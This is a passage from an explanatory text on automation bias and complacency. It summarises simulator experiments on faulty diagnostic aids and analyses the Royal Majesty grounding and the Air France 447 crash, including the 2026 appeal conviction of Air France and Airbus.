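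The first experiment had 56 participants, 42 of them with an aid. The researchers trained them for several hours, told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the next one incorrectly. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the false diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. The aids differed in how much work they took over after the diagnosis, but this did not significantly affect commission errors.

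Of the 18 who accepted the false diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, in three different ways:

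- Six had not looked at all the necessary readings.
- Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had looked, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call the second of these "looking but not seeing". Three of the four students said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been well below normal. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

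The recall test does not rule out that those four students read the true value and then misremembered it to fit their decision, much as the pilots remembered signs of fire. The timing in the first experiment suggests that they never took the value in, since people who notice a contradiction usually pause over it. With only four students, though, the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

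These distinctions affect which remedies could work. Putting the raw data on the screen, or making it quicker to reach, helps operators who don't look at it, but not those who open the right reading and see what the aid has led them to expect. Those operators need a task that requires reading the value, such as writing it down before they see the aid's diagnosis. A later section describes tests of a similar idea with doctors. Operators who notice the contradiction but follow the aid anyway need a reason to believe the instrument, or a rule about which source prevails. A record that an operator opened the right screen is weak evidence that they compared the reading with the aid's diagnosis. The Panama physicists' signatures on patients' charts were similarly weak evidence of a check.

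Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they opened 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed only 91% of the steps when they also had to try out a control. Students whose aid carried out the repair itself were the most likely to skip that extra step.

### What one failure teaches

The second experiment also tested how people respond to the aid after seeing it fail. The aid gave half of the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, two of these 44 students accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

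*Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, explained this with two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people check less. Because the aid is nearly always right, checking less usually does no harm, so they check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. After a single early failure, the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

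In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and kept this up even as their trust in the aid returned. This is close to what a trainer would want, because the students relied on the aid again but still cross-checked it. Asking operators how much they trust a system may therefore not reveal how carefully they check it.

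The experiment does not support the idea that a longer run of correct output makes people more credulous. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 accepted it after 20 correct ones. The numbers are small, and the longest sessions lasted only two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

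### Training, partners and accountability

Warning people about automation bias seems to help less than letting them experience a failure, though the two were tested on different tasks. Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, using the same gauges and map as before. One group learned in training that they could check the aid's instructions, and on average they followed 3.84 of six false ones. A second group learned that they must check, and followed 3.31. A third group, which also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups but still 43% of the false instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors.

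For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, but it had no measurable effect. One likely reason is that a prompt attached to every message, right or wrong, doesn't help people tell which ones to check.

Skitka also found no significant difference between students who worked alone and those who worked in pairs. Forty-eight students worked alone, and the rest formed 48 pairs of a pilot and a co-pilot. Across both groups, they followed an average of 3.25 of the six false instructions. If the members of each pair had been wrong independently at that rate, and either could have stopped a mistake, the pairs would have followed only about 1.8. Adding a person therefore doesn't automatically add an independent check. But the co-pilots had a page of multiplication problems to do as well as watching the display, so the result is little evidence about a partner whose only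 job is to check.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some of their professional pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more often, so this doesn't show that managers can make pilots check more by demanding it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reduced errors among students by holding them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000).

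### The dispute over complacency

Some researchers doubt that "complacency" explains any of this. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that such terms replace one label with another. An investigator can blame a missed failure on the operator's complacency, but often the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the failure. This kind of explanation can't be disproved, and it doesn't identify anything a designer could change.

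Moray and Inagaki made a different objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several things to watch should look only occasionally at one that rarely goes wrong, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often than that.

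In the life-support experiment, for example, suppose that a check takes 12 seconds and a wrong repair adds a minute. Checking then saves time only if the aid is wrong more than one time in five, and it was wrong once in 19. A student who stopped checking would have disobeyed the instructions but saved time. With a real crew breathing the air, a wrong repair would do far more harm, and the check would be well worth making. The students cut back on checking quite sensibly. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but continued to open about 93% of the necessary ones.

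Parasuraman and Manzey replied in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that researchers can measure complacency separately from its results. They can record eye movements or mouse clicks to see what people check, and compare that with what the task requires. Researchers can then test a claim that someone was complacent, because a person may check too little and avoid an error by luck, or check everything and still be wrong. Manzey and colleagues later observed both cases.

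This answers Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity better than it answers Moray and Inagaki's objection. In the life-support experiments, students' checking counted as adequate only if they checked every necessary reading every time. The researchers had told the students to do this but hadn't shown that it was the best use of the students' time.

Moray and Inagaki's argument also covers only some of the errors. It can justify not looking, but of the 29 students who accepted a false diagnosis in the two experiments, 16 had opened every reading they needed. They had already done most of the work of checking without benefiting from it. Even when an aid is nearly always right, a quick glance isn't a sensible way to save effort if it can't reveal an error, because it still takes some time.

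Parasuraman and Manzey upheld the main findings of the earlier experiments in their review. They concluded that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and practice alone does not overcome it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The experiment with early failures suggests that the right training can make automation bias much less common, though two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail still accepted its second false diagnosis.

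## The Royal Majesty: a cruise ship miles off course with a normal-looking display

The Royal Majesty was a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995, while its displays showed it in a deep-water shipping lane 17 nautical miles to the east. It was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Distances in this section are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

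In the simulator experiments, correct gauges contradicted a faulty aid. The Royal Majesty's officers had several displays that all showed the same wrong position, because each took it from the same receiver.

### Satellite positioning and dead reckoning

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver calculates its position by measuring radio signals from several satellites. The Royal Majesty's receiver was accurate to about 100 metres. It calculated each position from new measurements, so errors did not build up.

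Dead reckoning is an older method that needs no outside signal. A navigator or computer starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled since, using the ship's speed and compass heading. After an hour heading due north at 14 knots (nautical miles per hour), the estimate has moved 14 nautical miles north. If wind and current have pushed the ship half a mile west, the estimate misses that half mile, and the next hour's estimate starts from the wrong place. The error can keep growing until someone measures the position again.

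Raytheon, the manufacturer, designed the Royal Majesty's receiver in the 1980s, before the GPS satellite network was fully operational. Whenever the receiver lost the satellite signal, it automatically switched to dead reckoning, using the ship's speed log and gyrocompass.

### A loose cable and a one-second chirp

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile, which was normal so far from the American coast.

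At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. The signal returned briefly, then failed for good at about 13:12. The antenna cable had come away from its connector on the roof of the bridge. The cable ran unprotected across an area where crew members sometimes walked, but investigators could not establish whether anyone had tripped over it.

The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch. Its screen then showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it could not calculate a position from satellites. These letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), a reanalysis of the accident, notes that the letters were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, which looked the same as before. The screen measured about 7.5 by 9 centimetres and stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, next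 to the paper chart.

The officers went there every hour to copy the latitude and longitude onto the chart, more than 30 times over the voyage. They all testified that they had not seen the letters, though they knew what they meant. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" that Manzey and colleagues found in the laboratory.

The receiver had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot came from another company, STN Atlas, whose engineers had not programmed it to read that mark. They had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blanks, stop sending, or repeat the same position, while Raytheon's engineers had assumed that other equipment would check the mark. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal that a GPS receiver had switched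 to dead reckoning, so the estimates arrived with the same label as satellite positions.

The operating mode had changed and the figures now meant something different, but nothing at the officers' main console showed this. The autopilot kept the *estimated* position on the planned route while wind and current carried the ship itself to the west-southwest. According to the NTSB, the wind-driven current alone could account for about eight miles a day, and the wind also pushed on the ship's high sides. The drift averaged about half a mile an hour and bent the ship's path by less than two degrees, too little for anyone to notice in the open ocean.

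The ship grounded more than 34 hours after leaving Bermuda, and about 33 hours after the final loss of the satellite signal.

### Displays with a common source

The officers appeared to have three checks on the GPS position. They plotted it on the chart every hour, as the captain required. A map of the planned route, overlaid on the radar screen, showed the ship on course. The autopilot also made its own estimate of the position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS receiver's by more than 200 metres.

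None of these could reveal the error. The positions on the chart and the ship's place on the radar map both came from the GPS receiver, so they were bound to agree. The alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's estimate, but both were now calculated by dead reckoning from the same speed log and gyrocompass.

In earlier months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the antenna's view of the satellites, leaving a poor signal. The calculated position then jumped about, the radar map jumped with it, and the alarm usually sounded. The officers called this "chopping", and from it they learned to expect that they would see and hear a GPS fault. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna, and chopping became much less common. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the crew had come to believe that a stable map was a good map. But a complete loss of signal also produced a stable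 map, because dead reckoning moves the position smoothly.

An automatic logger on the back wall of the bridge did show that something was wrong. It took course and speed from the GPS receiver, and from the first afternoon it recorded a constant 12.7 knots and a course that alternated between 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°. Investigators later used this record to work out when the cable had failed.

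### The independent checks

The Loran-C receiver did not depend on the GPS antenna, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. Near the American coast, the two systems should have agreed to within about 500 metres. By the last evening they would have differed by about 15 miles. But the officers regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, so they had no reason to rely on it until they knew GPS had failed. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, said he did not use Loran-C to check the GPS position.

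The chief officer, who had the watch before him, testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, because the ship was probably well over ten miles off course by then and the NTSB found no sign of a fault in the Loran-C. The Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that the distance between two sets of coordinates is hard to judge without plotting them. That might excuse missing a gap of a mile or two, but the longitudes would have differed by nearly a third of a degree.

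The echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the ship, was another independent source of information. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water below the keel, but someone had set it to zero, the harbour setting, and nobody had changed it back. At the usual setting, it might have warned the officers up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The radar could also have revealed the error, because its echoes came from real objects even though its map relied on the GPS position. The second officer had reduced its range from 12 miles to six, which Lützhöft and Dekker describe as normal practice near the coast. The NTSB found that he would have seen Nantucket at the 12-mile range.

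### Six discrepancies in three hours

As the ship approached land, its surroundings stopped matching the display.

| Time on 10 June | Discrepancy | How the officer on watch explained it or responded |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | The buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane seemed to pass on radar, but nobody identified it by eye | The chief officer blamed glare from the setting sun, and the buoy was where he expected it |
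| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Fishing boats radioed a "cruise boat" and gave its position, about 17 miles from the displayed one | Nobody replied to them as the cruise ship |
| About 21:20 | The next buoy in the lane did not appear | The second officer thought that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy" |
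| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action |
| 22:20 | The ship veered to port and then sharply to starboard | The second officer began steering by hand; Lützhöft and Dekker say he suspected a steering fault |

The buoy on the chief officer's radar was probably one marking a wreck 15 miles from the entrance buoy. By coincidence, its echo appeared at about the right time and on the right spot on the radar map. The echo seemed to confirm the GPS position independently, but it was weak evidence because one buoy's echo looks much like another's. Their lights would have distinguished them, since the entrance buoy flashed in groups of four every 20 seconds and the wreck buoy flashed every two and a half seconds.

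The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lane and not normally visible from it. The fishermen had noticed the ship was in the wrong place, and one told the other in Portuguese that it was "not going the right way." Their calls in English gave the ship's position but did not mention any danger. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the calls, but considered it reasonable that he did not respond. He believed his ship was 17 miles from the position they gave, so the calls would have seemed meant for another vessel.

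The master tried to get independent evidence. He asked the chief officer three times about the first buoy and the second officer twice about the next one. Both times, the second officer falsely said he had seen it. He later testified that he had said so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master thought he was hearing about a sighting, but the second officer was relying on the same receiver as the chart and the map.

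Each discrepancy could have had a harmless explanation, and the officers treated each one separately. The operator in the storage-tank example needed to keep count of the discrepancies, but nobody on the bridge was in a good position to do that. The chief officer did not tell the second officer or the master that he had never seen the first buoy by eye. Nobody told the master about the lights either, although he came to the bridge shortly after the lookouts reported them.

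When the ship veered, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, set it to a range of 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He checked the chart and ordered a hard turn to the right. The ship struck the shoal at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond.

### Overreliance or reasonable mistakes?

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge as part of the probable cause. It said they were "sailing the map display" when they should have been using buoys and lookouts. It also blamed the design of the system, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, and the cruise line's training. The second officer had learned the system during three weeks of work on board, with no simulator training or exam. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's course, and no international rule required it to.

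Lützhöft and Dekker object that the Board cites research showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and then faults the crew for doing so. They start from *local rationality*, the principle that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. They also distinguish between information that is available and information that is *observable*, meaning that a person can grasp its significance while doing the job. The letters "DR" were available for 33 hours, but an officer who came to copy two numbers noticed only those numbers. They argue that, to the second officer, the missing buoy was the first anomaly, and a small one.

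Their account explains the first day of the voyage well. The master and all three watch officers missed the letters, which suggests a problem with the display more than with any one person's diligence. The Board largely agreed on this point, calling the fault a "silent" failure and criticising the tiny letters, the brief chirp and the unconnected alarm.

Lützhöft and Dekker's account of the last two hours is less convincing. The missing buoy was not the first anomaly if we count the lights that the lookouts had reported almost an hour earlier. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that lookouts tend to report everything, and that differences of rank or culture may have separated them from the officer, but they cite no testimony for either idea. Written instructions on the bridge required officers to call the master if an expected navigation mark failed to appear. Lützhöft and Dekker think the second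 officer may have treated reporting the buoy as the same thing as reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. This may explain his false answer, but it doesn't justify it. With shoals nearby and 1,509 people aboard, even a small doubt was reason enough to take a minute or so to read the Loran-C or lengthen the radar's range.

### What the rules now require

After the accident, STN Atlas took steps to adopt a newer version of the data standard and to stop customers from connecting receivers that could switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB recommended alarms that sound until someone silences them, and systems that compare independent position receivers. It also recommended that designers analyze how each component could fail and what would happen if it did.

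International standards now require a clear warning of lost position data, at least for newer equipment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, called for a warning when a receiver loses its position in *Performance Standards for Shipborne Global Positioning System (GPS) Receiver Equipment* (1995), adopted five months after the grounding.

IMO's *Performance Standards for Multi-System Shipborne Radionavigation Receivers* (2015) cover such receivers installed since the end of 2017. On an ordinary ship, the receiver must give a warning if it has not calculated a new position for seven seconds. It must then output the last known position and the time of the last valid fix, labelled so "that no ambiguity can exist". A frozen position would have set off even the Royal Majesty's alarm, because the ship was travelling 200 metres about every 20 seconds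 when the signal failed.

The displays and autopilot come under IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007), which apply to systems installed since 2011. These systems must:

- warn the crew when position data in use become invalid or unavailable;
- compare data from at least two independent sources, if the ship has them, and give a warning if they cannot verify the data;
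- keep unverified data out of automatic steering;
- show clearly which mode is in use.

The resolution still allows dead reckoning as a fallback, but the display must permanently show that the normal input has failed. These requirements closely match the NTSB's recommendations, though the resolution gives only general reasons for them and does not attribute them to the accident.

The IMO only recommends that governments apply these standards, but the main treaty on safety at sea requires navigation systems to be approved and to conform to the appropriate ones. Older equipment may follow the standards in force when it was installed, so a ship's protection depends partly on the age of its bridge equipment.

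Even new receivers can lose all their satellite signals at once. The 2015 standards require them to use at least two independent satellite systems, such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo, but make land-based radio signals optional. If a receiver uses the same antenna for both satellite systems, one loose cable can cut off both. The crew should then get a warning, but they would still need another way to find their position.

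## Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped as the stall deepened

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed probes for about a minute, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled near 38,000 feet and never recovered. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

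The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The BEA worked from the two flight recorders, which searchers recovered from a depth of 3,900 metres nearly two years after the crash.

The only alarm on the Royal Majesty was a one-second chirp, whereas the pilots of flight 447 heard several alarms at once. One of them, the stall warning, sounded correctly for 54 seconds without anyone mentioning it. It then stopped because the stall had become so deep that the software no longer accepted the measurements the warning depended on.

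### Stalls, speed probes and flight computers

The angle at which air meets a wing is called the *angle of attack*. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow over the top of the wing breaks up, the wing loses much of its lift, and the aircraft stalls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

The angle of attack differs from *pitch*, the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft with its nose slightly raised has a small angle of attack if it is flying level, but a very large one if it is falling. The pilots of flight 447 could see their pitch on a display, but only the computers received the angle of attack.

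The A330 measures its airspeed with three forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. Each senses the pressure of the oncoming air, and a computer calculates the speed by comparing this with the pressure of the still air outside. When ice crystals block a probe, the measured pressure drops and so does the displayed speed. In the BEA's example, an aircraft flying at 272 knots displays a speed of 97 knots and an altitude about 300 feet too low. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

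The probes feed three separate computers, so a faulty reading from one probe stands out against the other two. This protection fails if the same cloud of ice crystals blocks all three probes.

When the speeds disagree too much, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnect, and the flight controls change from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law has no such limit, so the pilots have to rely on a stall warning, a synthetic voice that repeats "stall".

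The disagreement also affects the *flight director*, a pair of green bars on each pilot's main display. One bar guides the pilot in roll and the other in pitch, and a pilot who keeps them centred follows the path the computers have calculated. The bars disappear when the computers lack two valid speeds, but the flight director stays switched on. Once two speeds have agreed for about a second, the bars come back by themselves, whereas the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button.

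### The first 46 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier to rest. A 32-year-old co-pilot with 807 hours on this type of aircraft was flying. His 37-year-old colleague, who was monitoring, had 4,479 hours on it. It was night, and they were in cloud with some turbulence.

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying took over, moved the stick sharply from side to side to level the wings, and pulled the nose up. The pitch rose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 within about ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. In a BEA simulation with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

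After 11 seconds the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the flight director and hold a set pitch and thrust, but neither pilot called for it. The monitoring pilot began to read out the messages on the central warning screen, which listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. Several computers had detected the faulty speeds, but no message listed them as the cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast.

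The monitoring pilot then noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. At about 37,500 feet, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The angle of attack was about six degrees when the warning began, 16 at the top of the climb, and over 40 by the time the captain returned, a minute and 37 seconds after the disconnection.

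### How the software silenced the stall warning

Within seconds of the captain's return, the warning stopped. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading. The designers therefore had the software treat the sensors' readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false alarms. In the deep stall, the speed probes no longer faced into the oncoming air, so the measured speeds fell below that threshold. The software then rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and the stall warning could not sound without a valid one.

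This reversed the feedback the pilots needed. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the readings became valid, and the warning started again. When he raised the nose, the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

The recorders show that the warning restarted ten times after the captain came back. On two of these occasions, the flying pilot was pulling the nose up as it sounded, and the BEA thinks he was reacting to it. Two cases are too few to show that he had learned to silence the warning by pulling up, and he never said what he was trying to do.

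The software also could not indicate that the angle of attack was unknown. The warning could only sound or stay silent, and the designers had assigned silence to both "safe" and "unknown". Silence is reasonable for an aircraft standing at the gate, but an airliner at 35,000 feet cannot fly normally at 60 knots, so a reading that low means that either the measurement or the flight has gone badly wrong. A warning triggered in flight could instead continue until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed, but a broken sensor could then leave a false alarm sounding for the rest of the flight.

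False speeds had already weakened the warning once, in a different way. A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack when the aircraft flies close to the speed of sound, so the software lowers the warning threshold as speed increases. In cruise, the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. Five seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the flying pilot's first pull on the stick raised the angle past the threshold, and the warning began. Then ice probably made all three speeds read far too low, so the software raised the threshold to about ten degrees and the warning stopped. The pilots heard two fragments, each lasting less than a second, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" With correct speeds, they would have heard about five seconds of warning and then another two seconds.

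The 60-knot rule probably did not cause the passengers' deaths. It took effect only after the pilots had failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA judged that by then it was doubtless too late to recover. The rule most misled the captain, who had not seen the climb. When he arrived, the warning was coming and going, and his two colleagues told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything".

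### Did the pilot follow the flight director?

The bars disappeared and returned several times. The flight data recorder stored when they were visible and usually their target.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Target of the pitch bar | State of the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0:12 to 0:16 | Level off at the cruising altitude | The nose was rising |
| 0:21 to 0:31 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | The monitoring pilot was asking for a descent |
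| 0:37 to 0:38 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft was still climbing |
| 0:42 to 1:35 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The stall warning sounded from 0:46 |
| 2:47 to 2:53 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft was stalled and falling |
| 3:52 to 3:53 | Not recorded | The aircraft was stalled and falling |

The first climb target was 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the pilot's inputs were already making the aircraft climb. The left and standby speed readings were both wrong at the time. The computers needed two of the three readings to agree, so at least one of the two they accepted was wrong.

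The recorder did not store the bars' position or the speed displayed on the flying pilot's side. The BEA recalculated the bars' position from other data, with some gaps. When the bars returned with a climb target, the pitch bar first showed a command to lower the nose, and the pilot's inputs were consistent with that. It then showed a command to raise the nose. Just before the continuous stall warning began, it again showed a command to raise the nose slightly more.

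We can only infer that the pilot flying followed the flight director's pitch bar. During the stall warning, the aircraft's symbol on the display stayed close to the bar and on average slightly above it. The BEA concluded that he had "likely" tried to follow the bar, perhaps because he took it as a guide back to the cruising altitude. It also wrote that nobody can be sure the crew followed the bars, or even noticed them appear and disappear. There is at least one other explanation for the match. Following the bar would have meant a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which is also the figure in the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off. He may have remembered that figure, though it was meant for a different phase of flight.

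The stall warning and the bars also conflicted. Both depended on valid speeds, so they returned together, at 2:47 by the recorded times. The warning required the pilot to lower the nose, but the bars had a target of climbing at 1,400 feet a minute, which in a rapid descent meant raising it. He pulled back, but the recorded data don't show whether he was following the bars, trying to stop the fall or reacting to the warning.

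If he did follow the bars, he made a commission error, like the simulator pilots who shut down a healthy engine. Automation bias could explain that error, but not why he and his colleagues also disregarded a correct automated warning.

### What the pilots could have checked

Pitch, engine thrust and altitude did not depend on the blocked probes, apart from an error of a few hundred feet in the altitude. Together they were enough to show that the aircraft was losing speed. Climbing takes energy, and if the engines do not supply it, it has to come from the aircraft's speed. If the thrust just balances the drag, then

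*v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh*

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds through the air before and after the climb, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height gained. The aircraft was cruising at about 461 knots through the air, or 237 metres a second, which the speed display shows as 272 knots because the air is thin. A climb of 2,000 feet (610 metres) reduces the true speed to 210 metres a second and the displayed speed to about 229 knots. When the left display recovered, after a climb of about 2,000 feet, it showed 223. The match is good, and the remaining difference is in the expected direction, because for much of the climb the engines were producing less thrust than even level flight required.

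No pilot would work this out in an emergency. But it is basic flying knowledge that a steep climb at cruise thrust uses up speed, and the BEA thought a better grasp of that rule could have helped the pilots considerably. The evidence was even simpler after the stall, because the nose was about 15 degrees above the horizon while the aircraft was losing thousands of feet a minute, which only happens in a stall when the engines are near full power.

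The monitoring pilot made one useful cross-check when he compared the instruments, told his colleague that "according to all three you're climbing", and asked for a descent. When the pitch began to fall, he probably concluded that his colleague would fix the problem, and he went back to looking for the cause of the failure.

The other pilot then switched the flying pilot's display to the third set of probes, apparently to give him a valid speed. Those probes were still blocked, while the flying pilot's own were just recovering, so his display showed a false speed for longer.

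Several other things made checking difficult. The pilots were surprised, and the one flying was struggling to level the wings. They could not see the horizon in the dark, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his stick. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. One pilot pressed a lit button next to the unlit one that would have silenced it.

About a minute after the disconnection, all three speed displays were correct again and showed 185 knots. For more than half a minute the pilots had both correct speeds and a correct stall warning, but by then they had little reason to believe either. No message had identified the speeds as faulty, so the pilots had no clear sign of when they could trust them again. The flying pilot may even have thought that he was going too fast. As the blocked probes cleared, the displayed speed jumped up, and an arrow that predicts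 the speed ten seconds ahead indicated rapid acceleration. The shaking of a stalling aircraft can also resemble the effects of excessive speed described in the pilots' theory courses. He said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the engines to idle.

### How other crews handled the same failure

The simulation supports the case for pilot error. Ice caused a temporary loss of speed readings, but the flying pilot's inputs turned it into a stall. The BEA found it fairly easy to explain his first sharp pull as a startled reaction in turbulence, but harder to explain why he kept raising the nose. His colleague corrected him too vaguely, and none of the three pilots identified the stall. Other crews in similar incidents had held a steady pitch or descended, and none had strayed far from their flight path. On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots also pulled up when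 the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

The same incidents support the case against the design and the training. The BEA compared crew reports from 17 of them and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many considered the stall warning inconsistent with their situation. The warning had sounded in nine of an overlapping set of 13 events, nearly always because of turbulence and only once because of a distinct control input. Such warnings were brief and mostly harmless, so crews had reason to doubt the next one, much as radiotherapy staff had learned to dismiss the Therac-25's pauses.

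All three pilots of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the exercise took place at low altitude and did not include the many messages they faced over the Atlantic. They had also encountered stall warnings in training, where they expected them. The co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

Before the accident, Air France, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk of icing under control because a procedure existed and no crew had come to serious harm. They had not noticed that crews seldom used the procedure. Earlier flights that met icing ended safely because their pilots kept the aircraft roughly steady until the ice cleared, but this was weak evidence that the next crew would do the same.

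The flying pilot's persistence in raising the nose remains the hardest thing to blame on the displays. But crews disbelieved the stall warning often enough that the manufacturer and the airline could have anticipated it, and both relied on that warning as the main defence once the automatic protection was lost.

### Acquittal in 2023, conviction in 2026

French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. According to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*, investigating judges dropped the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but both companies went on trial in 2022 after an appeal. In April 2023 the court acquitted them because it found no proof of a direct causal link between their actions and the crash.

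On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that verdict and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" and said the companies could have prevented it by acting sooner on known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training.

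The BEA's findings support the court on both risks, although the agency does not assign blame. Air France began replacing its older model of probe on 27 April 2009 and finished the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash. razomua.media adds that the airline had known of the problem earlier but had waited for advice from Airbus, and meanwhile only inspected the probes more often.

It is less clear that faster replacement would have saved the flight. The new probes came from the same manufacturer, Thales, and after the accident the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allowed only one of them on each aircraft as a precaution. Before the crash, EASA had studied the icing incidents and decided not to make replacement compulsory. The BEA has stronger evidence for the argument about training, which does not depend on the model of probe.

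The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the BEA's list of causes, which includes the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. But legal responsibility need not follow that list, because a court can accept that a pilot made the fatal inputs and still hold that the companies had a duty to prepare him for the situation.

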